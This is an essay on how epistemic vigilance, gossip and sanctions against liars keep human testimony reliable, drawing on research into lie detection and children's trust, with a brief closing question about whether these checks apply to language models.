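# Gossip, punishment of liars and epistemic vigilance as checks on human testimony, and whether they work on AI systems

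## Why does human testimony need checks at all?

Testimony is any statement that someone offers to another person as information, in speech or in writing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word in this broad sense, not just for statements in court. Much of what anyone knows about history, science, politics and other people comes from testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out. Testimony is useful only if enough of it is true, and speakers sometimes have reasons to lie. To protect themselves, people weigh what they hear and who says it, remember where they heard it, gossip about liars, and punish or avoid the liars they catch.

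If a friend who is a good sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you have every reason to believe her. If a stranger tells you the same thing, you may have no reason to doubt him, but you don't know whether he usually tells the truth. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether you are entitled to take his word. Eyesight can also be wrong, but testimony carries the added risk that the speaker is lying.

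A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. Philosophers have no universally accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), but this is close to the most widely accepted one. Under this definition, a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. A speaker who says something false but believes it has made an honest error rather than told a lie, however much harm the error does.

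The definition also excludes some deliberate deception. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went out with him last night. She means to mislead John, but by this definition she has not lied. Some philosophers would still call her answer a lie. The narrower definition is useful because it separates the question of whether a statement was false from the question of what the speaker believed when making it, which listeners often find much harder to answer.

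Human testimony needs checks mainly because speakers and listeners can have different interests. Error alone would be a smaller worry. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe in *Epistemic Vigilance* that other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we do not, so relying on their competence should benefit us even when we do it blindly. But while listeners want true and relevant information, speakers want to produce some effect in them, such as a purchase, a vote or a favour, and the statement most likely to do that may be false. Speakers have nothing to gain by misleading when they are teaching their own children or carrying out a task with the listener. Elsewhere the two parties' interests overlap only partly, as with an acquaintance who knows about Japanese prints and is a good guide to them unless she has one to sell.

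Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, set out the consequences as a small game between a speaker and a listener.

| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is truthful | Speaker gains, listener gains | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| Speaker is untruthful | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

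The speaker's result depends only on whether the listener believes her (her loss in the right-hand column is wasted effort). The listener's result depends on both whether he believes her and whether she is telling the truth. The game has no stable solution, because speakers would have reason to say whatever suited them if listeners believed everything, and listeners would lose true information along with the false if they believed nothing.

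Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gains 1 from believing a true statement and loses 4 from believing a false one. If a share p of all statements is true, believing everything brings him an average of p − 4(1 − p) per statement, which is above zero only when p is above 0.8. Below that level, a listener who cannot tell true from false does better to ignore everyone, and speakers whom nobody believes have no reason to go on talking. Sperber argues that if communication had benefited speakers at the expense of listeners, natural selection would have removed the habit of listening, and then speaking too. Since people still talk and listen, something must be limiting false testimony.

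Some animal signals are reliable because they take a lot of energy to produce. A weak peacock, for example, cannot grow an impressive tail. Speech lacks this protection because a false sentence takes no more physical effort to say than a true one. Other signals take little energy to produce, but dishonest signallers are punished afterwards. Sparrows have a badge of plumage that indicates fighting ability and takes little energy to grow, and *How online misinformation works* (2025) describes how birds with misleading badges face harassment, fighting or exclusion. Biologists call such penalties deterrents. Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language, argued in 2008 that deterrents also keep human speech reliable, provided that listeners can verify statements fairly easily and that speakers are penalised when their unreliability is discovered.

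People talk to the same neighbours for years, and a liar risks being disbelieved the next time she needs their trust. Sperber grants that this risk often keeps people truthful without further checks, but not always. Some lies are more credible than some truths, and a powerful listener may prize loyalty above accuracy and reward flattery. Michaelian (2013), in *The evolution of testimony*, thinks that Sperber overstates these cases and that testimony is reliable mostly because speakers are honest most of the time, whether or not anyone is watching them closely. Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty itself depends on hearers' vigilance.

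This disagreement is partly about what "vigilance" means. Michaelian uses the word only for detecting a lie while the speaker is telling it, which people do poorly. He counts later discovery, through physical evidence or other witnesses, as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. Both men accept that the prospect of later discovery gives speakers some reason to tell the truth. The strength of that reason depends on what happens after the lie.

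### From the falsehood to the cost

In *No communication without reputation, no reputation without communication*, a 2015 ICCI post for an online book club, Olivier Morin objected that Scott-Phillips's two conditions take too much for granted. In his example, a speaker says that a distant tree is full of apples, but the listener walks over and finds poisonous manchineel fruit.

For that falsehood to cost the speaker much, and for the cost to do any good, several things have to happen in order:

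1. The listener discovers that the statement was false.
2. He traces it to the person who made it.
3. Other people learn of it.
4. The speaker pays a cost.
5. Speakers who foresee such costs lie less.

Listeners discover false statements mainly through epistemic vigilance, the mental processes that guard against misinformation. Checking can be dangerous, since a listener who suspects that a fruit is poisonous manchineel and eats it to find out may die. Tracing a false statement to its speaker depends on source tracking, which means noticing, remembering and passing on where information came from. Michaelian concedes that memory for sources is generally poor, so a listener may learn that he believed something false but no longer know who told him.

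Gossip matters because lies are seldom public. A lie may be told to one person, who discovers later and alone that it was false. Gossip tells people who were not there, and so can turn one victim's private grudge into a reputation, which is an opinion of the speaker that a group has come to share. (*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* uses nearly the same definition.) The wish for a good reputation discourages lies and, according to *Someone told me*, also moves people to share information they could have kept to themselves.

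Punishment makes liars worse off. A sanction is any loss or harm that people impose on someone for breaking a norm, from a little lost trust to violence. A listener who quietly stops believing a liar has therefore sanctioned her, whether or not he thinks of it as punishment. The last step happens in the speaker's mind and depends less on how well the other steps work than on how well she thinks they work.

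Morin thought the listener also has to establish that the speaker lied rather than made a mistake. The psychologist Hugo Mercier disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that people trust a speaker less when her information turns out to be harmful, and that this alone gives her a reason to be careful. Morin answered that losing trust does not make an uninformed speaker better informed. She may also know something valuable next time, so shunning her is often a bad move, while shunning a deceiver would be a good one. Mercier replied that much bad testimony comes from people who repeat things without caring whether they are true, and that losing trust can make them more careful. He seems right that a crude check is better than none. But Morin's point still holds, because a check that punishes honest error as harshly as lying gives speakers a reason to keep quiet when they are unsure and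 a weaker reason to be honest when they are sure.

His other, deeper objection is that gossip is itself testimony, and the gossiper may be lying. Explaining reliable speech by reliable reputations therefore assumes some of what needs explaining. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip, although people often lie or exaggerate when they gossip in real life. In the model from *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, cooperation collapses once players can deceive one another about reputations.

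### When a lie pays

A simple condition ties the steps together. A lie pays when

b > d × k × v

where b is what the speaker gains by the lie, d is the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and traces it to her, k is the number of people who then withdraw from dealing with her, and v is what each of them was worth to her. The right-hand side is her expected loss. Vigilance and source tracking raise d. Gossip raises k. The size of v depends on how much the speaker needs the people around her.

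Suppose a lie gains the liar 10 and has a one in five chance of being discovered and traced to her, and each of her relationships is worth 5 to her. If only the victim would withdraw, her expected loss is 0.2 × 1 × 5 = 1, so she comes out 9 ahead on average. If the victim is no more alert but tells others, and fifteen people would withdraw, her expected loss is 0.2 × 15 × 5 = 15, so she ends up 5 behind on average. She breaks even at ten people.

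Gossip alone cannot always deter lying, however. If the chance of discovery is halved to 0.1, the liar's expected loss from the fifteen people is only 7.5, which is again less than she gains by lying. Because the terms are multiplied together, there is no deterrent if any of them is zero. Gossip therefore does not deter a speaker whose lies are never discovered, or one who wants nothing from her neighbours.

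False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because they narrow the difference in risk between lying and being honest. Suppose that an honest speaker also runs some risk, f, of losing the same fifteen people, through an innocent mistake or a malicious rumour. She then gains by lying when b > (d − f) × k × v. With d at 0.2 and f at 0.1, lying again adds only 7.5 to her expected loss, which is too little to deter her.

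The condition treats the speaker as someone who simply adds up gains and losses, and most people are not much like that. Michaelian lists drawbacks of lying that apply even if nobody ever finds out. People brought up to think lying is wrong tend to feel bad when they lie. Lying also takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because the liar has to invent a consistent story, watch her own behaviour and the listener's, and hold back the truth, which comes to mind by itself. Michaelian gives this effort more weight than the guilt. In the example with a single victim, such private drawbacks would have to exceed 9 to keep the speaker honest without gossip. Affection can also deter lying, since a speaker who cares about the listener will count part of his loss as her own.

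The calculation also leaves out factors that favour the liar. The gain from a lie usually comes at once and the loss later, and Sperber and colleagues note that people differ in how heavily they discount the future. A speaker who counts later losses at half their size would see the 15 in the example as 7.5. Victims also forgive lies, or at least tolerate them. People go on believing relatives, spouses, colleagues and politicians who they know have lied to them. Sperber argues that this is often sensible, because each of these people can tell the listener things that nobody else can, and a lie told in one situation is poor evidence about what the same person will say in another. So k may stay small even when everyone has heard about the lie. Michaelian judges such cases exceptional but does not count them.

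The formula leaves out fines, beatings and every other sanction except withdrawal. It also assumes the speaker can estimate d and k in advance, which she can do only roughly. It is still useful for seeing where a check might fail.

People now also ask language models questions. These are AI systems that generate answers using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. A model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, but it has no neighbours who might shun it, and few users can see how its earlier answers turned out. Which of the steps, from discovery to foresight, can still take place when the speaker is a language model?

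## How do listeners decide whom and what to believe?

A falsehood does the least harm when the listener discovers it before acting on it. The listener in the manchineel example could have walked to the tree, or he could have asked himself whether the speaker knew anything about fruit. Sperber and colleagues argue that people ask such questions all the time, mostly without noticing, and their theory of epistemic vigilance describes how.

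The theory starts from the difference between understanding a statement and accepting it. Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy has always thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic, but he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be worth knowing if it were true. The meaning that best fits his own beliefs is that Joan has some money, as almost everyone does, but that would make Barbara's reply pointless. Andy therefore interprets the sentence as though he were going to believe it, which Sperber and colleagues call a stance of trust. This trust is tentative, and he may still decide that Barbara is wrong about Joan.

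The same sentence prompts a listener to interpret it and to assess whether to believe it, and he starts assessing before he has finished interpreting. He accepts what he has understood unless his assessment turns up a reason for doubt. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. People trust one another not to collide, but they also keep a half-conscious eye on everyone's path and pay more attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

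Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks this account separates the two processes too sharply, because suspicion can change what a listener takes a sentence to mean. In an example she borrows from Sperber, Carol and John are at a party and their babysitter usually leaves at midnight. Carol has arranged for her to stay until one, and doesn't know that John has found out. At half past eleven Carol is bored and says "It's late", hoping John will think they must get home before the babysitter leaves. If John assumes that Carol is honest, he can't take her to mean this, because he knows that she knows it is false, so he looks for another meaning, such as that they might miss the last train. He understands what she means only if he suspects that she is trying to deceive him. If Mazzarella is right, listeners need vigilance even to work out what a dishonest speaker is trying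 to say.

### Judging the speaker and judging the statement

Source vigilance means judging a statement by the speaker's competence and honesty. Sperber and colleagues say that a good informant must be competent, meaning they have true information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this particular listener. The acquaintance who knows about Japanese prints and has one to sell is competent but perhaps not benevolent, while a devoted friend may know nothing about prints. Ideally a listener would judge each speaker afresh for each topic and occasion, but that takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression.

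Listeners form impressions of a speaker's trustworthiness very fast. In a study by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The two sets of trustworthiness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement), slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness. A longer look therefore changes the impression little, but this agreement doesn't show that the impression is accurate. People are also bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. Many social psychologists think that behaviour depends more on the situation than on character, which would make "she is trustworthy" a poor basis for predicting what someone will do. Sperber and colleagues reply that some people keep to a policy of honesty because they value their long-term reputation, so general judgements of character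 can have some basis.

Content vigilance means judging a statement by how well it fits what the listener already believes. A few statements need no comparison. A listener can accept a valid proof from someone he distrusts, and he will not believe anyone who says aloud "I am mute." But most statements have to be compared with background knowledge, and nobody could check each one against everything he knows. Sperber and colleagues suggest that understanding a sentence already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and that the listener checks it against those. This check takes almost no extra effort, but he can still accept a statement that contradicts something he knows if that knowledge does not come to mind.

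When the check does turn up a contradiction, the listener has three options:

1. He can reject the claim. If a drunk in the street tells him that there is a white elephant around the corner, he walks on. He would do the same if the drunk told him a friend's age.
2. He can correct his own belief. He had guessed that Gil was in his early twenties, but Gil says he is 29. The guess was a loose one and Gil knows his own age.
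3. He can reconsider how far he trusts the source. Lucy, whom he trusts, says that Gil must be in his early thirties. If he is also confident of his own estimate, he must either give it up or think less of Lucy's judgement, and choosing usually takes conscious thought.

A statement can also conflict indirectly with what a listener believes. Suppose he believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says that Gil is only 22. He knows that doctors train for many years, so he has to doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession. His opinion of Lucy then depends partly on how sure he already was that Gil is a doctor. A listener with firm but mistaken beliefs will therefore lose trust in people who could correct him.

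When a religious leader or a celebrated thinker says something that clashes with what followers believe, they may neither reject the statement nor doubt the speaker. Instead, they accept the words and leave it to the authority to say what they mean. One example from Sperber and colleagues is the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's "There is no such thing as a sexual relationship." Followers who do this cannot catch the authority in a falsehood, because they will reinterpret whatever he says.

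A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons. For example, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but instead of saying so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can then judge for himself what the visits suggest, without taking her word that Steve has a girlfriend. Mercier and Sperber believe that the main function of reasoning is to help speakers persuade vigilant listeners and to help listeners tell good arguments from bad ones. Arguments are especially useful to an honest speaker whom nobody knows. They can also help a dishonest speaker, because listeners may still take the reasons themselves on trust, as Andy may with the visits to New York.

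### Do people believe first and doubt later?

This theory assumes that a listener can understand a statement without believing it, but Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argued in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* that this is impossible. Following Spinoza, they proposed that people believe whatever they understand and reject it, if at all, in a second step that takes effort. Descartes had held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Gilbert and colleagues compare Spinoza's version to a library that labels only its fiction, so that a new novel looks just like non-fiction until it is labelled.

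If disbelief takes an extra step, distraction should make people mistake false statements for true ones but not the reverse. To test this, the three psychologists told 35 women at the University of Texas that they would be learning Hopi words. Each woman saw 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", with a nonsense word as the supposed Hopi noun. The word "true" or "false" appeared after most of them. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the woman had to press a button as fast as she could. Later she had to say which sentences had been true.

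The tone made little difference to true sentences, which the women identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false sentences, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. When the women mistakenly thought they had seen a new sentence before, they called it false more often than true, so they do not seem to have been guessing "true" whenever they were unsure. However, the 35% is based on only about seventy answers, because each woman saw just two interrupted false sentences.

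Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had any reason to care whether a twyrin was a doctor. Learning that it isn't tells you nothing, so there is little point in trying to remember it. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested how far the result depends on such material. They showed 20 Princeton students faces, each with a statement marked true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. Some statements would reveal little if false, such as that a person walks barefoot to work. Others would reveal a good deal if false, such as that a person owns a television, since not owning one is unusual. With the first kind, interruption again made students remember false statements as true. With the second kind, it had no such effect, and they remembered truth and falsity equally well.

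In a second experiment, 16 students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised words that fitted the statement, such as "optimist", faster when they knew the statement was true than when they didn't yet know whether it was. If people automatically believed what they read, there should have been no difference. However, Hasson and colleagues varied only how much the students could learn from a false statement, not whether they had anything to lose by getting it wrong.

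A 1993 study by Gilbert and others seems to answer the objection about trivial material. According to *Belief*, details marked false in a police report still affected the prison sentences that distracted readers recommended. But Hasson and colleagues point out that the details in this study, too, were uninformative when false.

More recent experiments have weakened the case for automatic belief without removing it. Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment in *Plausibility matters* (2022), but made some of the statements implausible. The bias towards "true" did not hold for those statements, which people seemed to register as false from the start, as content vigilance would predict. Ford and Nadarevic found a similar pattern in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (2025), but explained it differently. People's guesses about whether a statement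 had been marked true or false followed its plausibility, and they remembered the statement itself better when the marking matched its plausibility. So the pattern may come partly from how people fill gaps in memory, and may be weaker evidence of what they believed on first reading.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, separated memory from guessing in the same way. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, most of them with a badge saying whether the claim was true or false. People remembered both kinds of badge equally well, but if memory worked like Spinoza's library, they should have remembered only the "false" badges. The experiment did not distract participants, so it tests the labelling idea but not what happens when a listener is busy.

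In three experiments with 1,020 people in total, however, Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, found that merely reading a statement, with no good reason to believe it, can affect beliefs about other things. One statement was that no US astronauts had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, which falsely implies that the space shuttle *Columbia* did not break up in 2003. Reading such statements changed how true people later judged their implications to be.

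People therefore probably do not automatically believe what they are told, at least when a statement is implausible or knowing that it is false would be informative. But they can still accept falsehoods that they have no particular reason to question, especially when they are busy.

### Confidence as a commitment

A speaker who takes a seashell out of her pocket gives the listener evidence, but if she only says she has one there, he has to rely on her word. The philosopher Paul Grice thought that a speaker who tells someone something offers her own authority as a reason to believe it. Her commitment is how far she stands behind the statement and accepts blame if it proves false. "I'm certain" commits her more than "I think so", and three-year-olds already notice that some assertions are stronger than others.

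Confidence makes a speaker more persuasive, but it can also lose her more trust if she is wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail. After the error, a less confident witness could seem more credible. Vullioud and colleagues (2017) gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants trusted the confident adviser more until they learned that both had been wrong, and then they trusted the unconfident one more. Advisers lost less trust if participants had believed them for some reason other than their confidence.

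This penalty makes confidence informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker gains 3 in extra influence by sounding certain, and loses an extra 12 in trust if listeners find out that she was wrong. If listeners discover every error, sounding certain benefits her on average only when her chance of being wrong is below 3/12, or one in four. If they discover only half of errors, that threshold rises to one in two. If they discover none, sounding certain always benefits her, so listeners can't tell from her tone how likely she is to be right.

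### How vigilance develops in children

Children start checking what people say early. Mazzarella describes an experiment in which 16-month-olds saw pictures of familiar objects and heard them named. They were surprised when a person looking at the picture gave the wrong name, and also when a person with her back to it gave the right one. When the name came from a loudspeaker, they were not surprised, whether it was right or wrong. By age two, children often contradict statements they believe are false. At three, they prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before.

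Children prefer good informants before they understand deception. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested these abilities in three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the testimony of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. In the second, children were told that a speaker was a liar, and only those aged four or older understood that what she said was false. In the third, children were told that a speaker intended to deceive them. They began to recognise her lies at around four and kept improving through their fifth and sixth years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that vigilance has three parts that develop separately: a preference for kind speakers, an understanding that a statement can be false, and an understanding that someone may want you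 to believe something false.

*Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes how trusting three-year-olds can be. In one game, a sticker lay under one of two bowls, and an adult always pointed to the empty one. The children were told that she was "tricky" and that she would keep the sticker if they lost. They saw where the sticker had been after each round, but after ten rounds three-year-olds still had not learned to choose the other bowl. They are just as bad at hide-and-seek, and will tell the seeker where they are going to hide.

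Mascaro and Morin think three-year-olds follow the adult's finger because they expect communication to be honest, and that children change this expectation as they become more independent and spend more time with other children. They doubt that three-year-olds know better but can't stop themselves, because children of that age do reject a confident statement that contradicts what they can see. A set of five studies also found no reliable link between self-control and vigilance towards deception. Mascaro and Morin also don't think three-year-olds lack the idea of a false belief, since some already lie to hide something they have done wrong. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, use the same trusting attitude to explain why young children are poor at hiding and lying as well as at mistrusting liars.

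A training experiment supports this view. Three-year-olds find it easier to mislead an opponent by turning an arrow than by pointing. After practising with the arrow, they could also mislead by pointing, so they seem to have lacked the idea of deceiving more than the self-control to do it. It is still hard to tell whether a child has an ability but sees no occasion to use it, or has only a weak ability.

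### Is vigilance evolved or learned?

Children might acquire vigilance at similar ages because it evolved by natural selection, or because they all receive similar lessons. Which explanation is right affects how easily people could adapt their vigilance to a new kind of speaker.

Sperber and colleagues think that vigilance evolved together with communication. Since communication could last only if it benefited listeners too, selection would have favoured any way of sorting good information from bad that took little effort. They expect selection to have produced several specialised abilities, some of which people also use to choose partners for cooperation. Signs that children trust selectively from an early age fit this account. But the argument shows only that something must have protected listeners, and that could have been habits that parents taught their children. The evolutionary pressure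 would also have been weaker if, as Michaelian believes, testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues instead, in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), that cultural rather than genetic evolution shaped abilities such as imitation, language and mind reading (working out what other people think and want). She holds that children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, through explicit instruction from adults, according to Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* Genes still contribute something on this view. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) lists a "genetic starter kit" that includes tolerance of other people, attention to them, and strong general powers of learning and self-control, none of which is specifically for catching liars.

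To recognise a lie, a child has to work out what the speaker believes and what she wants the child to believe. If adults teach children mind reading, they also teach at least this part of vigilance, perhaps through remarks such as "he's only saying that" and "how does she know?" Content vigilance also depends on how sure a listener is of his own beliefs. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) argues that people learn to judge their own thinking mainly from others, although infants may inherit a basic form of this ability.

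Some of the existing evidence does not settle whether children inherit or learn the ability to judge whom to believe. Infants of 16 months already have more than a year's experience of people talking, so an early start does not prove inheritance. Three-year-olds learned nothing from ten rounds of the sticker game, which counts against simple learning from feedback, but Heyes gives more weight to instruction than to games. *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* (2022) places this shift between the ages of four and eight. Such slow progress fits a taught skill, although inherited abilities can also mature late.

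Even clear proof that children learn vigilance would not settle whether its origin is genetic or cultural, because selection may have made them quick to learn it. Selection could also have favoured genes that make a once purely cultural skill easier to acquire, a process biologists call genetic accommodation. Heyes objects in *Testing cognitive gadgets* that accepting this possibility would leave research on the origins of human thought without empirical constraints. She has a point, since a theory that allows any mixture of genes and culture rules out very little.

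Two comparisons would better separate the theories. The first would compare children who hear a lot of talk about lying and knowing with otherwise similar children who hear little. If adults teach vigilance, children who hear more of this talk should understand deception earlier, and training should also help them understand it sooner. If vigilance is mainly inherited, the age at which they understand it should vary much less. The second would compare an unreliable speaker with an equally unreliable signal, such as a light that points to the wrong box. If children with equal experience of both learn to distrust the speaker faster, they are probably specially prepared to deal with testimony. If they learn at the same rate, general learning may be enough to explain their distrust.

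The evidence so far fits a mixture of learned and unlearned abilities. Children may need little teaching to prefer accurate and kind speakers, since this preference appears early. Teaching could play a much larger part in their understanding of deceit, which appears at about age four.

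## How are lies found out, and how often?

By the time they start school, most children understand that someone may want them to believe something false. Recognising a particular lie is much harder, and adults do it badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment and decided on the spot from the speaker's words and behaviour. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since normally half of the statements were true.

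The judges recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard. They also called 39% of the true statements lies, so they were only eight percentage points more likely to disbelieve a lie than a true statement. The 47% is therefore not the share of lies that people find out.

Experience does not seem to help. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a separate analysis of individual scores, in which Bond and DePaulo found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individuals were right about 75% of the time, which is no more than luck would produce. Someone who guesses by coin toss on 16 statements, the number in a typical experiment, will get at least 12 (75%) right about once in 26 attempts.

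*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) discusses one explanation, which is that people have a false stereotype of how liars behave. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. But of the 46 studies of eye contact in a review that Michaelian cites, five found that liars looked away more, six found that truthful speakers did, and 35 found no difference. Lies do tend to differ from honest statements in some ways, such as being shorter and less plausible, but the differences are often small.

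Bond and DePaulo trace the stereotype to a double standard. People see their own lies as minor and practical and feel little guilt about them, but they imagine other liars as tormented by shame and fear. Most liars therefore don't fit the stereotype, while an honest person who is terrified of being disbelieved may. Even so, in its 2002 model instructions, a US federal court told jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

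Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people detect lies slightly better than chance because a few people lie very badly. He compares it to a test with 100 true-or-false questions. Ten are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other ninety are so hard that everyone guesses, so the average score will be 55 however able the students are. This would explain why training helps so little, and why accuracy depends more on who is speaking than on who is judging.

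Bond and DePaulo left out speakers whom the listener knew, but Grodniewicz, in *Effective filtering*, cites studies of couples, friends, and parents and children. Many found that people were worse at catching lies from someone close to them than from a stranger, although they felt surer of their judgement. Others found that they were slightly better, but still right no more than 65% of the time.

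If people misjudge lies because they attend to misleading signs, they might do better by ignoring most signs. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies, reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, using handwritten statements, transcripts, videotaped interviews and live interviews. People who considered only how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths, while those who judged intuitively did no better than chance.

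The benefit of using one sign rather than several is less certain. Zickfeld and Elbæk, in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, discuss two of the studies, in which some participants judged detail alone and others judged several signs including detail. Those who judged detail alone were right 59% of the time in one study and 66% in the other, compared with 54% and 59% for those who used several signs. The first study's results were only about two and a half times as likely if using the single sign helped as if it made no difference, which is weak evidence. The second study's were about eight times as likely. Even at 66% accuracy, a listener misjudges about one statement in three, and a liar who knows that the listener is judging by detail can invent some.

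### How people discover lies in everyday life

Outside the laboratory, listeners can ask other people, look for evidence or wait. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they had found out. Only about 11% had relied on the liar's behaviour at all, and about 2% had relied on it alone. Most had found out through other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew. Usually the liar was a friend, partner or relative, and the student found out hours, weeks or months later.

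In a later survey of 158 students in the northeastern United States, about half answered the same question, and the rest answered one about a lie they had *suspected*.

| What the student relied on | Discovered lies (75 students) | Suspected lies (83 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37% | 19% |
| Information from someone else | 36% | 7% |
| A confession | 15% | 1% |
| Conflict with what the student knew | 7% | 18% |
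| The liar's behaviour | 1% | 43% |
| A combination | 4% | 11% |

A liar's behaviour therefore seems to matter mainly at the start, when it raises suspicion. Suppose you ask a friend why he missed your party, and he blushes and says he was ill. He is usually relaxed, so you mention his excuse to another friend, who says she saw him at a different party that night. If a researcher asked how you discovered the lie, you would probably name the witness, although you would not have raised it with her if he had not blushed.

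Other surveys have mostly agreed with Park and Levine's. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, cite a pooled analysis of four studies in which 82% of the indicators people reported were unrelated to the liar's behaviour and 17% were behavioural. One study, by Sánchez and Masip (2020), did not find this pattern. Sánchez and colleagues also ran their own study, in which people spent ten weeks filling in a survey each time they thought they had detected a lie. Many of the discoveries were unexpected. People who were already suspicious looked for both behavioural signs and other evidence, but found the other evidence more useful.

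Experiments also show how much such evidence helps. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments by Blair and colleagues in which people who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also had information about the context were right 75% of the time. In a 2013 experiment by Bond and others, people who could only watch the speaker were right 51% of the time. Those who also knew what she stood to gain by lying or telling the truth scored 76%, and those who knew only her incentives scored 97%. The incentives must have predicted almost perfectly who would lie, which is rarely true in ordinary life. Still, people who had this evidence did worse when they could also watch the speaker.

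Nobody knows what share of lies people discover. The surveys start with lies that someone believes they have detected, so they leave out those that nobody noticed. People may also remember a confession or an incriminating photograph better than a slight hesitation. But when people do discover a lie, it is usually after the conversation, and often through information from somebody else, much of it gossip.

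### Why believe people by default?

Levine's truth-default theory explains why listeners seldom look for lies in the first place. By default, people presume that what someone tells them is basically honest. They abandon this presumption only when something triggers suspicion:

- The speaker has an apparent motive to lie.
- Her manner seems dishonest.
- Her statement is incoherent.
- What she says conflicts with something the listener knows.
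- Someone else warns him about her.

A trigger for suspicion gives the listener a reason to look for evidence, but it does not make him good at recognising lies. Suspicion without evidence makes people reject more statements, so they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and in experiments the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

Outside experiments, probably far fewer than half of statements are lies, so rejecting more statements can do harm. Suppose a listener hears 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true, and judges them as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's average judge. He will catch 47 of the 100 lies but also disbelieve 351 true statements. He will be right 596 times, while a listener who believed everything would be right 900 times.

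Believing a lie may do more harm than doubting a truth. With the earlier values of 1 gained from believing a truth and 4 lost from believing a lie, a listener who believes everything gets 900 − 400 = 500, while one who judges by the speaker's manner gets only 549 − 212 = 337. With these values, believing everyone is better than judging by manner whenever more than about 83% of statements are true. Michaelian points out that constant suspicion also takes mental effort, and that questioning people closely breaks the rules of polite conversation, so they may resent it.

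The default is therefore reasonable only if lies are fairly rare. Grodniewicz cites surveys from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Korea that suggest most people are honest most of the time. People tell one or two lies a day on average, but a few prolific liars tell most of them. People tell less than one serious lie every two days on average, and about 80% of the lies in Britain were white lies, such as exaggerated compliments.

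The average number of lies per person makes most people look less honest than they are, because a few people tell a large share of the lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people tell 150 lies a day between them. If five of them tell 20 lies each, the other 95 tell only 50 in total, or about one every two days per person. Someone who dealt with all 100 would be wise to trust most of them, but trusting his boss would be a mistake if the boss were one of the five.

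These surveys are limited because they rely on people to report their own lies and do not count true statements. One lie a day is a smaller share of what a talkative person says than of what a quiet person says, so the surveys cannot show what proportion of testimony is false.

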